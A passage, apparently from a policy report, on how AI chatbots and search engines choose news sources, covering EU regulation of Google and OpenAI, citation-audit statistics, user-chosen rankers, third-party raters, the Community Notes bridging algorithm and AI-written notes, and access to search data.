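The auditors will check whether OpenAI meets its duties under the DSA, not whether a chatbot should have believed the agency or the newspaper. None of the duties described here entitles a publisher to an explanation of why ChatGPT left it out. Researcher access may be more useful to publishers than the formal audit. For example, researchers with the right data could check whether companies get more citations once they start advertising with OpenAI, which has begun showing advertisements in 31 European countries and says they don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

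### The inquiry into demoted media sites

The Commission has also looked into how Google treats publishers in ordinary search, under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In March 2024 Google introduced a policy on "site reputation abuse", in which a trusted website hosts someone else's pages so that they rank higher. ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a respected medical site that hosts a page promoting online casinos. Publishers complained that Google was also penalising ordinary sources of income, such as sponsored sections and product reviews that earn a commission. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a manual demotion could remove such a section from search almost overnight.

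The Commission opened its case in November 2025, and Google offered changes the following May. In its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published on 28 August, Google announced that manual penalties under the policy would stop affecting searches in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) two days later. Google may instead treat a section of a site as separate from the rest, so that it gradually ranks on its own merits. Eligible publishers can take a dispute to mediation if asking Google to reconsider doesn't settle it.

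Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers" and said the Commission would monitor the new arrangement. "Repeal" overstates the change, since the policy still applies outside Europe and Google can still act against the same pages in Europe by other means. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that a newspaper's coupon section might rank about the same whether Google demotes it or just stops letting it benefit from the newspaper's reputation.

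ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes the DMA, argues that the change will make it easier for poor content to benefit from a reputable site's ranking. That depends largely on how well and how quickly Google separates the sections, and Google has given no timetable. If the separation works, the new rule is arguably better than the old one, because a newspaper's record in reporting is little evidence of the quality of its discount codes.

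Google changed the policy before the Commission had ruled on whether it was illegal, when a breach could have cost the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The case shows that a regulator can get a ranking policy changed within a year, much faster than in the shopping case, but it does not settle whether the policy was legal. It also provides little guidance on how an AI system should choose between two investigations of a chemical leak, because it concerned commercial pages on news sites. Google still applies the old policy to British users, though the CMA planned to discuss it with the company before the fair ranking rule takes effect.

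### How to audit citations

An audit needs a fixed set of questions and a comparison chosen in advance. Suppose an association of local newspapers wants to know whether an update has made a chatbot cite the river town's paper less often. Before the update, it writes questions about subjects the paper has covered, in words that residents might use. It asks each question in a new conversation and saves the answer, the links, the date, the model's name, the location and the type of account. After the update, it repeats the procedure. Each question needs several runs both times, because the sources can change from one run to the next.

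The number of answers needed depends on how small a change the association wants to detect. Let p₁ be the share of answers that cite the paper before the update, p₂ the share afterwards, and p̄ the average of the two. The number needed in each period is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if nothing has changed, the test will raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The figure 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test will detect a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. For a fall from 10% to 5%, the calculation is:

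n = [1.96 × √0.13875 + 0.842 × √0.1375]² ÷ 0.05² = 434.6

The association therefore needs about 435 answers from before the update and 435 from after it.

These answers have to be independent, but ten runs of one question aren't, because a chatbot that cites the paper once is likely to cite it again. If the association asks each question m times and the correlation between runs is ρ, it has to multiply the number of answers required by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same expression used earlier to show that five similar chatbots amount to little more than one judge. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 2,400 answers in each period, or 240 questions asked ten times each. Using the same questions in both periods should reduce this number, because the association can compare the answers to each question across periods.

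Small outlets are the hardest to audit. If a chatbot cites a newspaper in only 1% of answers, an auditor needs about 4,700 independent answers from each period to detect that the newspaper has lost half its citations. If the auditor checks 100 outlets at once, about five will appear to have gained or lost citations even if nothing has changed, so the auditor should repeat the test on those outlets before accusing anyone.

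A paper's citations might fall because it put up a paywall, published less or dropped in the search index that the chatbot uses, so the fall alone doesn't show whether its name is the cause. An auditor can isolate the effect of the name by swapping source labels, as Song and colleagues did. The auditor would give the model two equally good reports on the leak, one under the local paper's name and the other under a national paper's, and then swap the names. The auditor could also add evidence to the local report, such as dated sampling records, to find out how much better it has to be before the model chooses it.

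### What can spoil an audit

Chatbots and the web both change during an audit. A company may update a model without changing its name, and in the same week a big story elsewhere may push coverage of the river out of the search results. The best way to separate these effects is to ask the old and new versions the same questions during the same hours, but once a company has withdrawn the old version, usually only the company can do this. Requiring companies to keep old versions available to auditors for a few months would help a good deal.

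Personalisation also makes a ranking hard to audit, because the sources in an answer may depend on the user's location, earlier conversations and subscription. Researchers can make clean comparisons with new accounts, but these don't resemble the accounts of people who have used a chatbot for years. They can also ask volunteers to share their conversations, which are more realistic, but the volunteers may not be typical users and will all ask different things.

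Many auditors use a company's programming interface because it is quick and cheap, but it may not behave like the product the public uses. This difference may partly explain the conflicting estimates of ChatGPT's site-restricted searches. Tests in which the auditor supplies the documents measure how the model chooses among them, but miss any bias in the search that would normally find them. A thorough audit would combine such tests with questions put to the consumer product. It would also keep some questions secret, because a company that knew them all could adjust its system to pass.

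### The case against opening up the ranking

Google mainly worries that disclosure helps manipulators. The history of search supports this, since website owners bought links once they knew Google counted them. The CMA accepts this, so Google doesn't have to reveal the "proxy signals" it uses to estimate quality or anything else that could help people manipulate results. But this exception could conceal a good deal. If Google withholds details of a change because they are commercially sensitive, it has to tell the CMA what it has left out and why, but the notes contain no such duty for details withheld to prevent manipulation.

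The risk also depends on what the company discloses. If it says it favours environmental reports with dated sampling records, some newspapers will publish their records, which would be good. Others might forge them, much as *Sports Illustrated*'s website used fake reviewers. But forged records are easier to expose than a bought link, because someone can check them against the laboratory's. Companies could reasonably publish the standards that are hard to fake and show the other signals only to an auditor.

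The objection that regulators may end up deciding what is true is harder to answer. The CMA tries to avoid this by focusing on procedure and promising not to second-guess the purpose of Google's policies. But somebody has to interpret "objective", and the Commission took a position on substance when it called the spam policy unfair. The Federal Trade Commission went further by treating judgments about accuracy and journalistic standards as political viewpoints. A regulator can more easily avoid the problem by asking whether a company followed its own published criteria, or whether an identical article did worse under another name. Neither question requires an official to decide whether the article is accurate. The weakness of this approach is that a company could publish bad criteria and follow them.

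When a model learned a preference in training, the company may have no reason to give for it. Nobody decided to rank the newspaper low, and a model's explanation of its own choice may not describe what caused it. The company can still report what it has measured, for instance that the newspaper's name lowers its chance of selection by 20 percentage points when the content is the same. This wouldn't explain the preference, but it would give the newspaper something specific to challenge. The company might also be able to correct the preference without explaining it. Song and colleagues reduced small models' preference for Amazon by retraining them on balanced examples. After each correction, the company would have to test whether this works as well in a large commercial system and whether it creates new preferences.

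### Labels for readers

IPPR, the think tank that counted citations in British news answers, has proposed a lighter measure, which is to put standard labels on AI answers about news, similar to nutrition labels on food. The labels would show what kinds of source went into an answer, such as peer-reviewed studies or articles by professional news organisations. The label on an answer about the river might list two government pages, one company statement and no news reports. Residents could then see, without clicking on anything, that the chatbot had either left out the newspaper's investigation or not found it.

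Labels would be much cheaper than an audit and wouldn't require a regulator to rule on any particular answer. But they wouldn't give the newspaper a remedy, and someone would have to decide who counts as a professional news organisation. If a chatbot sorted the sources itself, it might label the Kalamazoo Beacon, the campaign site that ChatGPT cited, as local news. A label could also make a poor answer more convincing, as references can. A company could test this by showing the labels to a random half of its users and checking whether they were better than the rest at telling well-supported answers from weak ones.

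## Letting users, third parties and crowds do the ranking

Audits, appeals and labels would leave the company that runs a chatbot in charge of ranking sources. Readers could instead choose their own sources, subscribe to an independent rater or rely on the votes of a crowd. Versions of all three already exist, mostly in search engines and on social media, and their record gives some idea of how well they would work for AI answers.

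### Readers who choose their own sources

Google's Preferred Sources feature lets readers name websites they want to see more often. Articles from those sites then become more likely to appear in Top Stories, the box of news links in Google's search results. In May 2026 Google extended the feature to AI Overviews and AI Mode, where it seems to do less. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* describes a "Preferred" label on links to the chosen sites. Press Gazette reports that readers' choices also affect which sources the AI draws on, but PPC Land, which went through Google's documentation, mentions only the label. If the feature only adds a label, a resident of the river town who chose the local newspaper would notice its investigation more easily when an overview cited it, but the choice wouldn't make the overview more likely to cite it.

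By August 2026 readers had chosen more than 600,000 different sites, up from nearly 90,000 the previous December. Each site counts once, no matter how many people chose it, and Google hasn't said how many people use the feature. It says readers click on a site twice as often after choosing it, but it hasn't published the baseline or said whether the effect lasts. The feature isn't a priority for some publishers. The head of content growth at a lifestyle publisher told Digiday's *Media Briefing* that the team was more concerned with the general decline in search traffic.

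The main weakness of Preferred Sources is that readers can choose only sites they have heard of, so it mostly helps outlets that already have a loyal audience. Google also accepts only whole domains and subdomains, not folders within a site, so a reader often can't favour a newspaper's local reporting without favouring its opinion pages too.

Brave, a browser company with its own search engine, gives users much finer control. Since 2022 anyone has been able to write a "Goggle", a text file of rules that raise, lower or remove results from particular sites, and publish it for others to use. A residents' group could write one that puts the university laboratory and the newspaper first and removes the plant owner's website. Anyone could read the file and see exactly which sites it raises or lowers, which is rarely possible with a ranking. But writing a Goggle takes some skill, and no rule can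 bring up a page that is missing from Brave's index. Brave doesn't appear to publish figures on how many people use Goggles, but the number is probably small.

A chatbot user can write an instruction, and some chatbots can apply it to every conversation. General instructions to ignore sources have mostly failed in experiments, but more specific ones work better. Khan and colleagues had models choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. Without guidance, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time, and an instruction to prioritise price raised this to 70%. An instruction about delivery time raised the share of choices that went to the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%.

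An instruction can shift a model's preferences without fully overriding them, since the model still missed the best offer about three times in ten. GPT-4.1 Nano is a small, old model, and current ones probably follow instructions more closely. A request to look at the local newspaper first is more like the instruction about price than an appeal for impartiality, so it may well have some effect. But the search still has to find the newspaper, and the user has to know it is worth asking for.

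European law will give users one more choice. ChatGPT's new legal status means that any recommender system it uses must include an option that doesn't rely on profiling, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026). Users who chose that option would avoid a ranking based on their personal data, but they would get OpenAI's standard ranking instead of one they had chosen.

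### Independent raters and who pays them

Most people will never write ranking rules, but they might let an organisation they trust do it for them, which is the idea behind middleware. The social network Bluesky has come closest to putting it into practice. Since March 2024, anyone has been able to run a service there that labels posts and accounts. Users subscribe to the services they like and decide whether a given label hides a post, covers it with a warning or just appears beside it. In 2025 Bluesky also began letting some organisations, including *The New York Times*, confirm that accounts are genuine, though Bluesky still chooses which organisations can do this.

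Volunteers do much of the hard work of labelling on Bluesky. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, warned in 2021 that middleware companies would struggle to find revenue and that each would have to duplicate much of the others' expensive work. Keller also raised a privacy problem, because a service that filters someone's feed may need to see what their friends have posted. Middleware for a chatbot might need to see the user's questions, which could be about an illness or a divorce.

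NewsGuard charges readers directly for its browser extension, which has shown its scores inside ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026. Novaknown notes that this is an add-on, not a warning built into the chatbots. The score appears beside a source the chatbot has already used, so it can help a reader spot a bad source but not find a good one that the chatbot left out.

An earlier experiment suggests that such scores change little for most people. In 2020 Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked a random share of more than 3,000 Americans to install NewsGuard's extension, which at the time showed ratings in search results and social media feeds. On average, it didn't measurably improve the quality of the news they read or make them less likely to believe false claims. But people who had been visiting the most unreliable sites did read better-quality news. They are probably among the least likely to pay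 for a subscription, so a free warning that is on by default might do more good than a paid one.

The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders launched in 2018, certifies an outlet's procedures rather than judging its articles. An outside auditor checks those procedures, including how the outlet corrects mistakes, discloses its owners and separates advertising from news. This makes accusations of political bias harder to sustain, because the auditor never has to decide whether a story is true. The audit would probably catch a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, which hid its purpose, but it wouldn't catch an honest newspaper that had misread the laboratory's results. It might also count against a good newspaper with three reporters and no time to document its procedures.

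Whoever pays a rater gains some power over it, as Meta did over its fact-checkers. An outlet that pays for its own certification is a customer the certifier doesn't want to lose. Readers have the fewest conflicting interests, but few of them seem likely to pay.

A new rater may also just concentrate the same power in a different organization. If every chatbot adopted NewsGuard's scores or the same certificate, the newspaper would face one gatekeeper instead of five, and a single rating mistake would affect it on every chatbot. Third-party rating spreads power only if several raters compete and chatbots let users switch between them.

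### How Community Notes measures agreement

In the Community Notes programme on X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Rewarding agreement across a divide in this way is called bridging-based ranking. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the same principle for its own version of the programme.

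Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's original name, explain how the scoring works. The model predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and iₙ is the note's own helpfulness. The last term, the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint, is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates raters' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, and X doesn't ask them about their politics. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if iₙ was at least 0.40 and classed it as unhelpful if iₙ was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings.

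Suppose someone posts that the river is safe, and a volunteer adds a note saying that the state agency took its samples upstream of the leak. The raters are residents, with a viewpoint of +1, and employees of the plant, with a viewpoint of −1. To keep the sums short, let the baseline be 0.3, assume that nobody is unusually generous, and hold these values fixed. The model then has to find the values of iₙ and fₙ that make this total as small as possible:

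average of (rating − 0.3 − iₙ − fᵤ × fₙ)² + 0.15 × iₙ² + 0.03 × fₙ²

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings. The other two are penalties that keep the terms small, and the penalty on the note's own helpfulness is five times as heavy as the other. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and the note's helpfulness term accounts only for what viewpoint can't explain.

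If five residents and five employees rate the note, and all but one employee find it helpful, the total is smallest when:

1.15 × iₙ = 0.60 and 1.03 × fₙ = 0.10

This gives the note a helpfulness of 0.52, so X shows it. If nine residents find the note helpful and the only employee to rate it doesn't, the equations become:

1.15 × iₙ + 0.8 × fₙ = 0.60

0.8 × iₙ + 1.03 × fₙ = 0.66

The solution is a helpfulness of 0.17 and a viewpoint of 0.51, so the note stays hidden.

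| Who rated the note | Rated it helpful | Note's helpfulness (iₙ) | Note's viewpoint (fₙ) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 residents, 5 employees | 9 of 10 | 0.52 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 9 residents, 1 employee | 9 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.51 | No |
| 10 residents | 10 of 10 | 0.11 | 0.57 | No |

Twitter's earlier system showed any note that at least 84% of its raters found helpful, so it would have shown all three. The real model estimates everyone's terms together, and X has made it much more complicated since 2022. The system also filters raters. In the original version, people's ratings counted only if at least 66% of their early ratings had matched the outcome. This test and a similar one for note writers removed about half of all ratings. Such filters keep out careless and malicious raters, but they can also exclude someone who is often right when most people are wrong.

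Agreement between opposed camps is a sign of quality, but it doesn't guarantee truth. If the plant's employees reject an accurate note because they fear for their jobs, the note stays hidden however good its evidence is. A chatbot company could use the same method to rank news outlets, favouring those that people on both sides find reliable. National newspapers would get plenty of ratings, but the river town's paper might get too few to have a score.

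### What the notes achieve

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. In Twitter's randomised test, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts than people who didn't. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme, reports that later studies found reductions in reposting or spread of 46% and 62%. It also cites a study that judged 97% of a sample of notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate.

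The notes also have some appeal across party lines. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. The notes made both groups less likely to agree with a misleading post, with no significant difference between them. Republicans responded better to the notes than they do to professional fact-checkers, although the survey asked about particular notes and not the whole programme.

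But most notes never appear, and those that do are often late. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed about 1.8 million notes and found that only 11.5% reached agreement on publication. Notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, though the typical delay may be shorter because a few very slow notes can raise the average. Authorship is also concentrated, with the most active 10% of contributors writing 58% of the notes.

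Measuring coverage requires a set of posts that people doubted. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, identified such posts from public replies in which users asked Grok whether a post was true. Their sample of these requests from January and February 2026 covered 29,294 posts. Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of the posts, and X showed one on 3.3%.

Those figures make coverage look worse than it is, because many of the posts didn't need correcting. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. But even if all 968 displayed notes were on posts that Grok rated false, they would cover only about one in ten of those posts. Grok gave about 30 answers for every post with a displayed note, so people who want a quick verdict have a reason to ask a single company's chatbot instead of waiting for the crowd. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception,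 reports that contributors have proposed far fewer notes since Grok arrived, though nobody has shown that Grok is the cause.

X's rules also prevent the crowd from defending an accurate post. Contributors can write a note saying that a post isn't misleading, but X never displays such notes to the public. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 of these notes on the posts in their sample. If the newspaper posted its investigation and the plant's supporters called it fake, the crowd could add a correction to the post but could not publicly confirm that the post was accurate.

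A small, determined group can get a note taken down. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note earned helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about a day. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal was responsible, but other research makes it plausible. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) finds that negative ratings from a small group with a different viewpoint contribute to notes disappearing. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites evidence that a small share of low-quality raters can keep helpful notes from ever appearing. The rule that keeps a one-sided majority from controlling the system also gives each side something close to a veto over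 notes.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes, while people continued to rate them. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between then and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of these AI-written notes, more than double the rate for notes by people. In the first three weeks of May, according to Indicator, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible to the public.

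Indicator described the people behind such accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, but the largest operator was the platform's owner. Miller and colleagues report that their own Grok-based AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. That share alone puts the HHI for displayed notes above 2,700, well above the level Nielsen treats as highly concentrated.

The AI writers have eased the shortage of notes. The number displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had notes only from AI systems, so many of those posts might otherwise have had none. Another 30% had notes only from people, so human writers still matter. X's AI writer, which received 22% of all ratings, also uses raters' time efficiently because it deletes notes that look likely to fail.

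The people who rate notes still decide which ones appear, but they can choose only from the notes that have been proposed. X's system picks which posts to examine, researches them and chooses the sources to cite. Its developers trained one of its models on notes that people had found helpful, which teaches it to write what raters will accept. That is good if raters reward accuracy, but it could also lead the model to avoid true statements that one camp dislikes. If the company gave Grok a new instruction about which media to trust, as it has done before, the change could affect half of the notes that the public sees. X has reduced this risk by publishing the system's code and prompts and by making it use the same public interface as its competitors.

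X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Grok drafts a note, contributors suggest changes, and Grok revises it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that the suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. Yet only 1.8% of the joint notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. The joint notes mostly concerned posts that nobody else had written about, and few people rated them. AI can now supply as many notes as anyone wants, so the main limit is how many people are willing to rate them.

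### Many rankers, few indexes

Having many rankers doesn't guarantee many independent judgments, because rankers that rent the same search index or run on the same model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. PPC Land, summarising the European Commission's research, reports that Google handles about 90% of the world's searches and Bing about 5%. Most smaller search engines send at least some queries to a larger company and show its results. This dependence is also risky because the larger company can withdraw access, as Microsoft did in August 2025 when it closed the programming interface that many small search engines and AI tools used to get Bing's results.

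On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors under the Digital Markets Act. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must provide anonymised records of what people searched for, which results they saw and in what order, and which ones they clicked. Providers of chatbots that search the web can apply for the data. Google doesn't have to reveal its algorithm, and recipients may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models or to copy Google's results systematically.

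Google had offered search data since 2024, but its privacy method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. A full set for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. Only one company signed up, and it bought a small sample. The new price has to reflect Google's cost of sharing the data, plus a reasonable return. Fortune's *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals by 2027* (2026) reports Google's complaint that the data will go to "unfamiliar companies". Google also said its security team had needed less than two hours to link searches under the draft rules to named people. The Commission revised the rules before adopting them, and recipients have to pass an audit before they get any data.

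This could help new rankers considerably, but the privacy rules remove much of the data that small search engines most need. These engines already see plenty of common queries but lack data on rare ones, and Google will leave out queries that contain rare terms, such as full names and street addresses. A search that named the plant's manager might therefore be missing.

The shared clicks will also reflect Google's ranking, because people mostly click on what they see first. A competitor that learned from them could inherit Google's preferences even without copying its results. The Commission has limited this risk by capping each company's access at five years, which gives recipients a reason to develop their own technology. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of operation there or more than €50 million in investment. These requirements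 would exclude a new ranker run by a group of libraries or local newspapers. Google has until January 2027 to settle its prices, so it is too early to know who will use the data.

Public indexes would give small rankers a different starting point. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has long published copies of billions of web pages, and a European research project called OpenWebSearch.eu opened a pilot version of a shared index in 2025. Neither includes Google's record of what people found useful. They may also miss many good sources, because large websites often allow only a few crawlers. Nearly all allow Google's because they need to appear in its search results.

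Open-weight models, which anyone can download, similarly reduce dependence on AI companies. A group of libraries could run one on its own computers, write its own instructions about sources and publish them. It could also retrain the model, which can change the outlets the model favours. But the group would inherit any gaps in the training text the original developer chose. It would be most independent if it also chose its own index, but few organisations can afford to do both well.

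### Do people choose rankers that agree with them?

Even independent rankers might make public debate worse if people used them to avoid disagreement. Brave has offered ready-made Goggles for news from the left and news from the right, so a reader can pick one side with a single click. A chatbot user who mentions their politics in a saved instruction might get a partisan ranking without asking for one, since giving a model a party identity changes how it rates outlets.

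There is good evidence that people's own choices are more partisan than what a search engine shows them. Ronald Robertson, who had worked with Epstein on the search experiments, led a study of Americans' browsing during the 2018 and 2020 elections, published in *Nature* in 2023. Google showed people on the left and right fairly similar news, but what they chose to read, on Google and elsewhere, was more partisan and less reliable. A ranking that followed their preferences would presumably bring the results closer to what they already read.

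People already sort themselves between AI systems by political party to some extent. Wack and Warren cite research by Thomas Renault and colleagues on people who asked AI accounts on X to check posts. Those who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both accounts were on the same site, so differences in access can't easily explain the split.

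But the two groups may not have been getting very different answers. Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of Grok's verdicts. Excluding posts it couldn't resolve, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that people who choose chatbots along party lines will be told different facts, but it also limits how much of a second opinion a Republican would get by asking Perplexity, or a Democrat by asking Grok.
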